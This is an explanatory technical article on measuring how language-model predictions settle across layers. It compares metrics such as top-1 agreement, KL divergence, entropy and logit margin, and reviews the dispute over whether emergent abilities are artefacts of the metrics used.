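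Ali and colleagues also skipped the layers where entropy rose or fell the most, chosen separately for each multiple-choice question. In the Llama models, skipping the single layer with the largest rise reduced accuracy to chance. In three of the four Gemma models, skipping the layers with the largest rises did more damage than skipping those with the largest falls, and in the fourth it did less. The Llama result may be due more to the layer's position than to its adding candidates. Entropy in those models starts low and climbs, so the largest rise probably comes early, and Lad and colleagues found that deleting the first layer was catastrophic in every model they tested. Ali and colleagues used skipping random layers as their comparison, which would only sometimes remove such a layer.

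### Which measure for which purpose

Top-1 agreement is the right measure of whether a model could stop at a given layer and still give the same answer, because the outcome is yes or no. It is a poor measure of how quickly the model reached that answer. Probability is suited to measuring how often the model would produce a token if it sampled from that layer, but like top-1 agreement, it exaggerates changes near the crossover and hides them elsewhere.

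KL divergence from the final output is the better measure of the whole prediction, since it doesn't require the researcher to pick a correct answer or a rival. Researchers should report it with top-1 agreement, as the protein study did, and give its median as well as its mean. Entropy is useful for measuring how many tokens are still likely, provided the researcher also records which token ranks first.

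To find out how gradually a single token's prediction changes, the logit margin is the best starting point, because it follows a straight line when each layer adds the same amount of evidence and σ stays the same. The rival should be the same token at every layer, since otherwise the curve can bend just because a different token has become the strongest rival. Plotting the two tokens' scores separately shows whether the margin rose because the rival's score fell, and plotting N and σ shows whether the normalisation is responsible for the jump. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures and trusting the logit difference most when the measures disagree. If most of N's rise happens within one layer while σ barely changes, neither softmax nor the normalisation can have created the jump.

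## The dispute over emergent abilities and what it shows about metrics

Similar problems arise when researchers plot task scores against model size instead of against layers. On some tasks, small models do no better than guessing and large ones do much better, with a steep rise in between. The rise could come from the models themselves or from how researchers score and average the models' answers.

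Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if small models lack it and large models have it. They conclude that extrapolating from small models could not predict such an ability. Each point on their plots is a separate model. On a set of arithmetic problems that included three-digit addition, scores stayed close to zero until model size reached 13 billion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 68 billion for Google's LaMDA. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while those with 70 to 280 billion did substantially better.

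Wei and colleagues also warned that exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right, could make gradual improvement look like emergence. In the six tasks they checked, the loss on the correct answer improved across small models even while their scores stayed flat. But they considered the metric an incomplete explanation at best, partly because scores also jumped on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to match.

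### How exact match bends a smooth improvement

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the metric explains much more than that. They start from the observation that a model's loss usually falls smoothly as the model grows. Suppose the loss per token follows a power law in the number of parameters N, with constants c > 0 and α < 0:

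loss(N) = (N/c)^α.

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, so that probability is

p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α),

which also improves smoothly. If an answer has L tokens, all of them must be right, and errors on different tokens are independent, then

accuracy(N) ≈ p(N)^L.

Token edit distance is an alternative metric that counts the tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. It is roughly L·(1 − p), so it falls linearly as p rises. The table compares the two metrics for an answer of ten tokens.

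| Accuracy per token | Exact match on ten tokens | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 0.30 to the exact-match score, more than raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 does. A model that gets half its tokens right would produce a perfect answer only about once in 1,000 attempts, so a test of 100 problems would probably record a score of zero. The flat part of the curve can therefore come partly from having too few test questions.

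Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not really independent, and the bend in the curve depends on that independence. If a model always got all ten tokens right or all ten wrong, exact match would equal the accuracy per token, and the metric would not bend the curve.

Researchers usually plot scores against the logarithm of N. On that axis, under the formula, longer answers shift the curve to the right without making it steeper. To reach the same accuracy on L tokens as on one, a model needs L^(1/|α|) times as many parameters. With α = −0.5, a ten-token answer needs 100 times as many. Longer answers look more emergent because this shift brings the flat lower part of the curve into the range of model sizes that researchers test.

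Gaps between model sizes make the rise look even more abrupt. Schaeffer and colleagues could query four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. If α were −0.5 and c were 1 billion, these models would have per-token accuracies of 0.18, 0.42, 0.68 and 0.93. Their exact-match scores on ten tokens would be 0.00, 0.00, 0.02 and 0.47. Almost the whole rise would fall between the last two models, but the larger one has 26 times as many parameters.

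### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation by having the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. For answers of four or five digits, accuracy jumped as the models got larger, but the token edit distance of the same outputs improved smoothly. When they generated more test problems, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as the formula predicts. These experiments make a strong case that the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic came from the metric, because only the scoring of the same outputs changed.

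Their second test used BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand, more than 92% appeared under one of two metrics, exact match or multiple-choice grade. The latter gives 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. The percentage would be weaker evidence if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics anyway. For more direct evidence, Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA's score jumped under multiple-choice grade. The jumps disappeared when they rescored the tasks with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the true outcome.

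Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of sudden abilities. They tested autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image and rebuild it. As the autoencoders grew larger, their average error fell smoothly, but the number of images with error below a chosen cut-off rose suddenly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved smoothly on single images, but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when they got credit only for classifying several images all correctly. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that it caused any particular jump in a language model.

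Schaeffer and colleagues add that BIG-Bench offers very many curves to choose from. At least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families give some 88,000 combinations (they put the total at about a million), and some of the curves may show a jump by chance.

The paper says that it does not rule out emergent abilities, and claims only that some reported ones appear to be mirages. Schaeffer was less cautious in an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), where he said that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

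### A tipping point under continuous scores

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted scores against pre-training loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size.

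On eight of the datasets, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of maths word problems), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Du and colleagues tested whether the metric caused this delay by rescoring MMLU and C-Eval with the probability of the correct choice and with the Brier score. With both metrics, performance still began to improve only after the loss fell below a certain level.

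The Brier score also improved before the tipping point, but Du and colleagues explain that a model can improve its score without learning anything about the questions. If all four options are correct equally often, a model that always gives the first option a probability of 1 has an average Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better). A model that gives every option 0.25 scores 0.75. Neither model uses the question, so an improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 shows only that the model has become less overconfident. In their experiments, the score was no better than 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold.

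Du and colleagues use the same argument against Schaeffer and colleagues' result for LaMDA, which showed smooth curves on four tasks. They think only the largest model beat guessing on those tasks. This depends on their assumption that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the Brier score by the number of options, which would explain why some of the plotted values were so low.

They also criticise an earlier study that measured the log-probability models assigned to the correct option. It rose smoothly, but so did the log-probabilities of the wrong options for most of training, so the models were not getting much better at distinguishing the correct option from the wrong ones. The logit margin avoids this problem because it subtracts the competing option's score from the correct option's.

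A shortage of test questions cannot easily explain the flat part of the MMLU curve. With 14,042 questions, a guessing model's accuracy has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, so an improvement of one or two points should be visible. The case for a real starting point is weaker for the maths problems, which Du and colleagues scored only by exact match. Performance starts to climb gradually after the tipping point rather than jumping, so the evidence supports a real starting point for improvement on MMLU and C-Eval, but not a sudden arrival of the full ability.

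### Two clusters of training runs

Most scaling curves show one training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) repeated the training with many random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the training data. In one experiment, they trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

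At many sizes the runs formed two clusters, one with high accuracy and one with low. As the models grew, more runs succeeded and the average accuracy rose fairly smoothly, but the most common result jumped once enough runs fell in the high cluster. A researcher who trains one model per size will usually see something close to the most common result, and so may see a jump at a size where the chance of success has risen only a little.

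Exact match could have created these clusters, so Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous error score. They took the largest token loss in each answer, averaged these losses over the answers, and still found two clusters. A continuous score can also create clusters if it compresses large differences into a small range. Softmax, for example, can turn a single broad group of logit margins into two groups of probabilities, one near 0 and one near 1. This is less likely with loss, which keeps growing as the correct token becomes less probable.

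One change in these experiments was abrupt however the researchers summarised the runs. No run succeeded in smaller models, but some did as soon as the model had three layers or, in a separate comparison, two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret these thresholds as the minimum capacity needed to learn the task. Models had to be larger still before most runs succeeded, so a curve based on a single run could put the minimum in the wrong place.

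Repeating the full training of a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much. Zhao and colleagues instead took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters, randomised its final attention layer and output step, and trained it further on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most copies scored near 0%. With 10%, some still scored near 0%, while others reached 25%, the level of guessing, or more. With more than 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or higher. At 10%, the copies' losses on MMLU also formed two clusters, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001).

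A model that guesses among four options gets about 25%, so a copy that scores near 0% was not giving valid answers. Zhao and colleagues describe these copies as failing at the multiple-choice format. Much of the split therefore reflects whether a copy had relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions, so it is weak evidence about how suddenly models gain the knowledge being tested.

The mean can also change abruptly. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions, using data that could lead them to learn either of two grammatical rules. Mean accuracy jumped from near 0% to 80% when sentences favouring the correct rule made up 10% of the relevant data. At that point some runs scored 0% and others 80–100%, so readers cannot tell from the mean how many runs had learned the rule or how well those runs applied it.

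### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

Averaging can also create a jump by hiding earlier changes. Suppose four models, from smallest to largest, score 0.40, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.70 on the easy half of a test, and 0.30, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.50 on the hard half. Their overall scores are 0.35, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.60. Performance appears flat and then suddenly improves, although scores on both halves were changing from the start.

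Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, report this pattern in real data. They tested 56 models on MMLU, sorted its questions into ten groups by difficulty, and scored each answer by the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the correct option. On the hardest questions, performance first fell as training compute increased and then rose. On the easiest questions, it rose, fell and rose again. These trends roughly cancelled each other until performance on the easiest questions began its second rise, at about the point where overall accuracy began to rise sharply.

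One explanation for the early decline on hard questions is that models learn a misleading shortcut first. For example, one MMLU question asks in which direction heat *doesn't* flow. Small models assigned an average probability of 0.18 to the correct answer and 0.29 to an answer that would be correct without "doesn't".

The overall continuous score still rose sharply for MMLU and an arithmetic task, but it was smooth for a set of Persian questions. Replacing accuracy with a continuous measure therefore doesn't always remove a jump, which may come from combining questions that behave differently.

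The way Wu and Lo defined difficulty may exaggerate the pattern. They classed a question as hard if the models below the take-off point did badly on it, then plotted the performance of those same models. If small models share a bias, such as a preference for option A, questions whose answer is A will look easy and the rest hard. The two groups' curves would separate even if the models' answers didn't depend on the content of the questions. This could explain why the curves move apart, but not readily why both later rise. Sorting the questions with one set of models and plotting the results of another would be a better test.

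Wu and Lo also used the pattern to predict performance. They fitted separate curves to the easiest and hardest thirds of the questions, using only models below the take-off point, and averaged the two forecasts. The average predicted the later rise on MMLU, while a single S-shaped curve fitted to overall accuracy did not. However, they chose the take-off point by eye and selected curves to suit the shapes they had already seen, so this is weaker evidence than a forecast made before the larger models' results were known.

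### The debate since 2025

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but that other discontinuities remain, including the clusters of training runs.

Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, likewise treat the two sides as describing different cases of one formula. They prove that a score with a cut-off can jump while a model's confidence changes gradually. If k separate parts of an answer must all be correct, the model size needed to pass a given cut-off grows by a factor of k^(1/α), where α is now positive. Schaeffer and colleagues' formula gives the same factor. Alpay and Alakkad also tested a group of recent language models on answers with several parts. The exact score stayed near zero until one model passed, while a graded score rose smoothly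 across the group. When they gave models feedback from an automatic checker, a jump caused by scoring disappeared, but a real weakness in arithmetic remained.

In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Havlík (2025) objects that arguments over metrics and loss thresholds miss what emergence is. He calls an ability emergent if it arises from the interaction of many simple units and nobody can derive it from their individual behaviour. Such an ability could improve gradually, so his argument does not help to decide whether a curve shows a real jump.

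The best-supported conclusion is that different jumps have different causes. For GPT-3's arithmetic, changing the scoring metric removed the jump. For MMLU, improvement seems to begin at a definite point even under continuous metrics, although learning the multiple-choice format may account for some of the improvement. In the small addition models, separate training runs really do produce models with very different abilities.

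### What carries over from model size to depth

A cut-off has the same effect when results are compared across layers, as the jump in top-1 agreement showed. Requiring several tokens to be right has a similar effect. If the logit lens recovers 80% of the tokens in ten-token answers at one layer and 95% at a later layer, and errors are independent, the share of complete answers it recovers rises from 11% to 60%. A researcher who plotted only complete answers might infer a new stage between those layers.

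Du and colleagues' point about guessing applies to KL divergence. At an early layer, the logit lens may confidently return the input token. If its output at a later layer is closer to the general frequency of words, KL divergence from the final output can fall a long way, even though the prediction has little to do with the particular text. Researchers can check for this by calculating the same divergence for a fixed distribution of word frequencies. If the layer's divergence falls but stays above that baseline, the fall is weak evidence that the model has begun to form a prediction specific to the text.

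Mixing unlike tokens can hide or create a transition, just as mixing unlike questions can. A layerwise average may stay flat while one group of tokens rises and another falls, then jump when both groups begin to rise. Researchers can look for this by plotting the groups separately, but they should define the groups by a property such as word frequency or prompt type, rather than by the trajectories they plan to plot. Otherwise they risk the same problem as Wu and Lo's difficulty groups.

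The median can jump, just as the most common result across seeds can. Suppose each token's score is either 0 or 1, and the share of tokens with a score of 1 rises by 5 percentage points per layer. The mean then rises steadily, but the median switches from 0 to 1 when that share passes 50%. A histogram of scores at each layer would show two groups, with tokens moving gradually from one to the other.

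A transformer's layers are steps in a single computation, so the trajectory of one token across them records a sequence of changes that actually took place. A curve for one question across model sizes joins separately trained models, and the smaller models are not earlier states of the larger ones. A jump between two sizes may therefore come from the random seed used in training. The seed cannot explain a jump between two layers of the same model, because both layers come from one training run, but it can still affect whether another copy of the model shows a jump at the same layer. Checkpoints from a single training run are more like layers because they are successive states of one model, which is why Wang and colleagues could follow individual tokens through training.

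Researchers can also measure every layer, which avoids gaps like the 26-fold one between the two largest GPT-3 models. However, KL divergence from the final output and top-1 agreement with it always reach a fixed value at the last layer, while a larger model is not guaranteed to reach any particular score on a task.

Half of the original claim about emergence was that new abilities are unpredictable, and this half has no direct counterpart in depth. Wei and colleagues were concerned that small models might give no warning of what a larger model, perhaps one not yet built, could do. Continuous metrics are useful there partly because they make forecasting easier. A researcher can measure every layer of an existing 48-layer model, so no layer needs to be forecast and a layerwise measure that changes smoothly does not have this advantage.

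## Finding the layer at which each token's prediction settles

With a suitable measure, researchers can follow single tokens through the layers instead of averaging over them. They usually reduce each token's trajectory to one number, its transition layer, and then look at how these layers are distributed. Different rules for finding the transition layer can give very different answers for the same trajectory.

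### Five rules for one trajectory

Suppose a model has six layers, and the token it finally predicts has ranks 40, 3, 1, 2, 1 and 1 at layers 1 to 6.

| Rule | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First crossing | The first layer at which the token reaches a chosen rank, here rank 1 | Layer 3 |
| Last crossing | The layer from which the token stays at that rank or better | Layer 5 |
| Saturation layer | The layer from which the model's top-ranked token stays the same | Layer 5 |
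| Largest one-layer change | The layer with the biggest improvement in rank | Layer 2 |
| Centre of a fitted sigmoid | The midpoint of an S-shaped curve fitted to the ranks | Between layers 1 and 2 |

The first and last crossings differ because the token briefly drops out of first place at layer 4. If the threshold were rank 3 instead of rank 1, both crossings would be at layer 2.

Last crossing and saturation give the same layer here because the researcher is tracking the model's final prediction. If the researcher tracked the correct answer instead, and the model got it wrong, the model's prediction would still saturate at some layer, but the correct answer would have no last crossing.

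The largest-change rule can pick a different layer if we use the logarithms of the ranks instead of the ranks. It also picks a layer for every trajectory, even one that improves at a nearly constant rate.

A fitted sigmoid uses all the layers, so one noisy value affects it less. But it assumes the trajectory moves from one plateau to another. This example has no plateau before the drop, so the result in the table holds only if the researcher fixes the plateaus at 40 and 1. The fit also smooths over the reversal at layer 4.

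First crossing is the right rule for finding the layer at which an answer first becomes available, but last crossing is better for finding the layer at which the model could stop without changing its answer.

The "settling depth" in *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is a first-crossing rule, although the paper describes it as a strict notion of settling. The rule measures how far each layer's prediction is from the final one using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence with a fixed maximum. It tracks the smallest divergence so far, and the token settles at the first layer where this running minimum is 0.5 or below. Because a running minimum can never rise, a token whose prediction comes close to the final one and then moves away still counts as settled.

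Chen and colleagues use this rule to count the tokens that settle in roughly the last 15% of layers. The count depends on the cut-off. In GPT-OSS-20B, raising the cut-off from 0.25 to 0.75 reduced the share of late-settling tokens, because more tokens came within it at earlier layers.

### The largest change in an average

Researchers can also apply these rules to an averaged curve, but the resulting layer describes the average rather than any single token. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested four models on 100 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets. They ranked the four answer options at each layer and averaged the rank of the option that the model finally chose. The layer with the largest drop in this average is their "hard decision layer".

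For Qwen3-4B on the QASC science questions, the average rank of the model's final choice fell from 2.31 before layer 25 to 1.04 after it. Since ranks run from 1 to 4, the final choice must have been outside first place on at least 44% of questions before the drop and at most 4% after it. So it moved into first place there on at least 40% of questions, which is good evidence of a shared switch in the ranking. The options' scores may still have changed gradually.

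For Llama 3.1 8B on the harder MMLU-Pro questions, the same rule gives layer 18, where the average rank of the final choice fell only from 2.72 to 1.97. The standard deviation across questions barely changed, from 1.11 to 1.05. At least 32% of the final choices were still not ranked first, so those answers must have settled at a later layer. Applying the rule to each question separately would show how many have their largest change at layer 18.

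### Reversals and last-layer changes

Reversals like the one at layer 4 of the example are common. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports the share of 204,800 tokens for which the tuned lens first ranked the correct next token top at each layer of a 12-layer model. Including the embedding before the first layer, these shares add up to 46.9%, but the model's final top token was correct only 39.0% of the time. So for about 8% of all tokens, or one in six of those for which the correct answer ever ranked first, it lost first place by the end. The paper calls the first time the correct token ranks top "first lock-in", but that label doesn't fit these cases.

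In some reversals, the model drops a word that it was about to produce. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tracks the probability of a word that the prompt tells a 28-layer model not to use. The word's average probability peaked a few layers before the end and then fell when the model obeyed, but kept rising when it disobeyed. A first-crossing rule with a low enough cut-off would give the forbidden word a transition layer in both cases, although the model produced the word only when it disobeyed.

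The gap between the first and last crossing can also be informative. Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, gave a model several documents, one of which contained the answer to a question. When that document was in the middle, the correct answer first ranked top at about the usual depth, but the model took many more layers to settle on it. Recording only the first crossing would have missed most of this effect.

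Other tokens settle only at the last layer. In *Darkness Visible*, for example, "second" first becomes the top prediction at that layer in a prompt about the speed of light. These tokens need separate treatment because the last layer's top token is always the final prediction, and there is no later layer to show whether a change there is stable.

*Looking Beyond the Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) found that predictions are less reliable when they change at the last layer. When GPT-2 XL's top prediction was wrong, its second-ranked token was correct 32% of the time if it had been stable for at least seven layers, but only 17% of the time if it changed at the last layer. The paper's definition of saturation therefore leaves out tokens that settle at the last layer. Other definitions include them, which makes the average settling layer later.

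### Parts of speech and the tokens of a fact

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) contains the best-known comparison of transition layers between kinds of token. Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens on four models and recorded the first layer at which each model's final prediction reached a given rank. They chose the first such layer to measure the minimum computation needed to produce a token.

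For each part of speech, every model received 100,000 passages from Wikipedia, each cut off at a random point. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first reached rank 1 near layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives first reached it near layer 20. The pattern was the same for the last crossing.

In a test of fact recall with answers of one, two or three tokens, Pythia-6.9B's one-token answers first reached rank 1 near layer 15. In three-token answers such as "New York City", the first token did so near layer 27, the second near layer 20 and the third near layer 12. This makes sense, since "City" is easy to predict after "New York".

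Gupta and colleagues included only correct answers in these results because, when the model is wrong, it is hard to tell where its answer ends or whether it is stating a fact at all. In a separate check, they had Gemini 2.5 find the wrong answers that were still factual claims and mark where they ended. In these answers, the third token still appeared in an earlier layer than the first. But answers with several tokens no longer took more layers than one-token answers, so that part of the result depends on whether the model was right.

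The three averages also come from different sets of prompts. For Pythia-6.9B, the first token's average covers 409 prompts, the second's 846 and the third's 924, so more than half of the prompts in the second average are missing from the first. To find out whether the tokens of a single answer usually appear at successively shallower layers, a researcher would have to compare tokens within the same answer.

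### What the group means leave out

Determiners can reach first place near layer 5 on average even if most of them do so at other layers. Some may rank first immediately because the model's early predictions are mostly very common words. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of top predictions at layer 1 but 33% of final predictions. Almost 80% of those early predictions later changed.

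These figures imply that in at least 15% of all passages, the model's guess at layer 1 was one of the ten tokens and matched its final prediction. That is nearly half of the 33% of passages where the final prediction was any of the ten. The average for determiners could therefore combine many that rank first from layer 1 with others that reach first place much later, and few that reach it near layer 5.

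Gupta and colleagues checked whether the tuned lens was creating these guesses. They trained a new lens in which "the" counted for a thousandth as much, and "the" still ranked first very often in early layers. The guesses therefore seem to come from the model. But a correct default guess doesn't show that the model has finished working out that word. Using the last crossing doesn't solve this, because a default guess that is never replaced also has its last crossing at layer 1. A useful comparison would be how often "the" ranks first at layer 1 when the model's final prediction is a different word.

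Another of their results suggests that tokens vary widely within the groups. At layer 10, the top token was almost twice as likely to match the final prediction for function words and punctuation as for content words. If nearly all the function words matched by then, so did about half of the content words, ten layers before the average layer for their group. If few content words matched, most function words didn't match either, even though determiners first reach rank 1 near layer 5 on average. Either way, a large share of at least one group must have reached rank 1 far from the group's average layer, or reached it and then lost it.

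The layer-by-layer shares in *Darkness Visible* show that a mean can be misleading. They include only tokens for which the correct answer ranked first at some point. The correct answer first reached the top rank at the embedding or layer 1 for about 21% of these tokens, at layers 2 to 5 for 11%, and at layers 6 to 12, the last seven, for 68%. The mean is layer 6.6, counting the embedding as 0, but only 16% of the tokens reached this point at layers 6 and 7, the two nearest the mean. The most common layers were layer 1 and layers 8 to 10.

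Even the order of group averages can change with the data. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) studies models that apply the same layers repeatedly and can stop after a different number of passes for each token. On simple children's stories, numerals took the most passes on average. On educational web pages, ordinary words took 4.25 passes and numerals 3.81. The paper attributes the change to the text, since the stories contain simple arithmetic while numbers on the web pages are often isolated and hard to predict. The two experiments also used models of different sizes, so the text may not be the only cause. An average for numerals in one dataset may not hold for another.

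### Settling in order of rank

Saturation normally refers to the top-ranked token, but Lioubashevski and colleagues extended the term to lower ranks. The second saturation layer is the layer from which the second-ranked token stays the same, and so on for lower ranks. They tested GPT-2 XL on 60,000 tokens from 100 news texts and analysed only tokens whose top-ranked prediction had saturated within the first 85% of layers.

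On average, the top-ranked token settled before the second-ranked token, the second before the third, and so on down to the fifth. The researchers suggest that the model performs a series of separate tasks, settling one token before moving to the next.

The order is much weaker in single predictions than in the average. A strict form of Kendall's tau measures the order in each prediction. It is 1 if every pair of ranks saturates in order and −1 if none does, and two ranks that saturate at the same layer count as out of order. The mean was 0.187, so on average about 59% of pairs were in order. The coefficient was zero or negative for about a third of tokens. The average order therefore does not mean that most predictions go through the five steps one after another.

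They also trained a simple classifier to identify the current task, meaning the highest rank that has not yet saturated, from the residual stream at a single layer. The classifier was right 91.4% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Each layer appeared equally often in every class, so the classifier could not rely on depth alone. They present this result as support for separate tasks, along with an experiment in which they injected activations from one token's run into another's.

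They then repeated the analysis on a copy of GPT-2 XL with random, untrained weights. Its predictions also settled in order, down to the fourth rank. A classifier identified the current task with 86.1% accuracy, compared with 33.3% by chance. This accuracy is not directly comparable with the earlier one because there were three classes instead of five, but both are far above chance.

Lioubashevski and colleagues conclude that settling in order is intrinsic to the transformer architecture. The result also weakens the case for reading the order as a decision process, because an untrained network has learned nothing about language and so isn't selecting the best next word and then the second best. If its predictions also settle in order, and a classifier can identify its current task, neither finding is enough to show that a trained model makes decisions one at a time.

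Part of the order follows from the definition of saturation. If the token in second place overtakes the one in first, both places change at the same layer. First place can change without affecting second only if a token jumps to first from third or below and the old leader drops below second. This should be rare, so second place should rarely saturate before first. It can easily saturate later, because the tokens in second and third place can still swap after first place has settled.

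Random scores can produce a similar order of settling among the lower ranks. If we draw tens of thousands of scores from a normal distribution, the gap between the first and second is on average about twice the gap between the second and third, and about three times that between the third and fourth. If the later layers make small changes of similar size to all the scores, the closest scores will swap most often. Lower ranks will therefore tend to change for longer, even if the network has no separate task for each rank.

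Training seems to strengthen the order. The mean tau was 0.187 in the trained model and 0.082 in the random one, and 67% of tokens had a positive coefficient in the trained model, compared with 49% in the random one. These differences are better evidence of what the model has learned than the trained model's results alone. Researchers who find an order in transition layers should therefore run the same analysis on an untrained copy before treating it as a sequence of learned stages.

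### Late settling in recent models

In *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, Hu (2026) measured saturation layers in six open models with about 7 to 21 billion parameters. Each model continued nine prompts, always choosing its most probable next token, and Hu used the logit lens to read the model's predictions at each layer.

The share of tokens that settled in the last quarter of layers ranged from 33% in Llama 3.1 8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B, and was over half in five of the six models. In gpt-oss-20B, the median token settled 87% of the way through the layers, so a cut-off at 85% of the layers, like that of Lioubashevski and colleagues, would exclude more than half of its tokens. In five of the models, the mean settling point was earlier than the median, which Hu attributes to a few tokens that settle early.

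The logit lens may make predictions appear to settle later than they do. In the 12-layer model studied in *Darkness Visible*, the logit lens ranked the correct token first less often than the tuned lens did at every layer except the last, where the two agree. At the eighth layer, the logit lens ranked it first 17.0% of the time, compared with 24.6% for the tuned lens.

The comparison between models is also uncertain. Llama 3.1 8B was the only model with no training after pre-training, and it had the smallest share of late-settling tokens. But it also repeated itself heavily, using only 45 different tokens in one run of 2,048. Its lower share could come from the repetitive text, the lack of further training, or both. None of the prompts used the chat format that some of the other models expect, so those models may behave differently in normal use.

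Many tokens can settle late even if the late layers behave no differently from the early ones, because settling depends only on the last change in the top token. Suppose the top token has a 5% chance of changing at each layer of a 32-layer model. About 34% of tokens would then change at least once in the last eight layers, and would therefore settle there. With a 10% chance, the share would be 57%. To find out whether late layers are special, a researcher could plot the share of tokens whose top choice changes at each layer and look for a rise near the end.

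Hu also found that entropy first rose and then fell with depth. In gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-8B, a logistic curve fitted the fall well for single tokens, with a median R² of about 0.91. The fall came around the middle layers, before most top tokens had settled. Hu suggests that the distribution narrows first, then the top token settles, and then the lower-ranked tokens do.

Some of the gap between the first two steps could come from measuring them with different rules. The midpoint of a fall usually comes before the last change, even within one trajectory. In the six-layer example, the centre of the sigmoid was between layers 1 and 2, but saturation came at layer 5. A better test of the proposed sequence would use a last-crossing rule for both measurements, for example comparing each token's saturation layer with the layer from which its entropy stays below half its peak.

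## Measuring spread between tokens and width within them

Transition layers show how many layers apart different tokens change, but not how many layers each change takes. With every token's full trajectory, a researcher can measure both using the law of total variance.

Take a token whose score rises from 0 to 1 and never falls. Its increase at layer ℓ is

w(i, ℓ) = m(i, ℓ) − m(i, ℓ−1).

The increases are never negative and add up to 1, so we can treat them as a probability distribution over layers. Its mean, μ(i), is the centre of the token's change. Its variance, v(i), measures how widely the change extends around that centre, and is zero if the whole change happens in one layer.

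The average of these distributions over all tokens is the slope of the averaged curve, M(ℓ) − M(ℓ−1). By the law of total variance, the variance of that slope is

total variance = mean of v(i) + variance of μ(i).

The mean of v(i) is the variance within tokens, and the variance of μ(i) is the variance between them. The earlier formula for logistic changes is a special case. This version works for any rising shape, even if every token has a different one. *Flagellar dynamics reveal fluctuations and kinetic limit* uses the same law to separate variation within single bacterial cells from differences between cells.

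### The three sets again

In the invented 32-layer model, tokens in Set A jump at different layers, tokens in Set B all make the same sixteen-layer climb, and tokens in Set C make eight-layer climbs that start at different layers. A climb made of equal increases at n successive layers has a variance in layer position of (n² − 1)/12, which is 21.25 for sixteen layers and 5.25 for eight.

| Set | Variance within tokens | Variance between tokens | Total | Within-token share |
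|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 21.25 | 21.25 | 0% |
| B | 21.25 | 0 | 21.25 | 100% |
| C | 5.25 | 21.25 | 26.5 | About 20% |

Sets A and B have the same averaged curve and so the same total variance, but the within-token share separates them completely.

Researchers should report the within-token width in layers as well as its share of the variance, because the share alone can mislead. Each token in Set C takes eight layers to change, but a reader who sees only the 20% share might think the tokens change fairly abruptly. Variance squares distances, so the smaller source of width looks even smaller. In standard deviations, the within-token width is 2.3 layers and the between-token spread is 4.6.

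They should also calculate the within-token share from scores that have not been thresholded. The 0.5 threshold turns every token in Set C into a one-layer step, which reduces the share from 20% to zero.

### Trajectories that fall

The method fails if a score falls as well as rises. Suppose a token's score jumps from 0 to 2 at layer 10, then drops to its final value of 1 at layer 12. The changes, 2 and −1, still add up to 1, but weighting the layers by them gives a mean of layer 8, before the score has changed at all, and a variance of −8.

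*Darkness Visible* showed that reversals are common. A researcher could count every change by its absolute size instead, but the result would no longer describe the averaged curve, where rises and falls cancel. It is safer to report how many tokens reverse and apply the decomposition only to the others.

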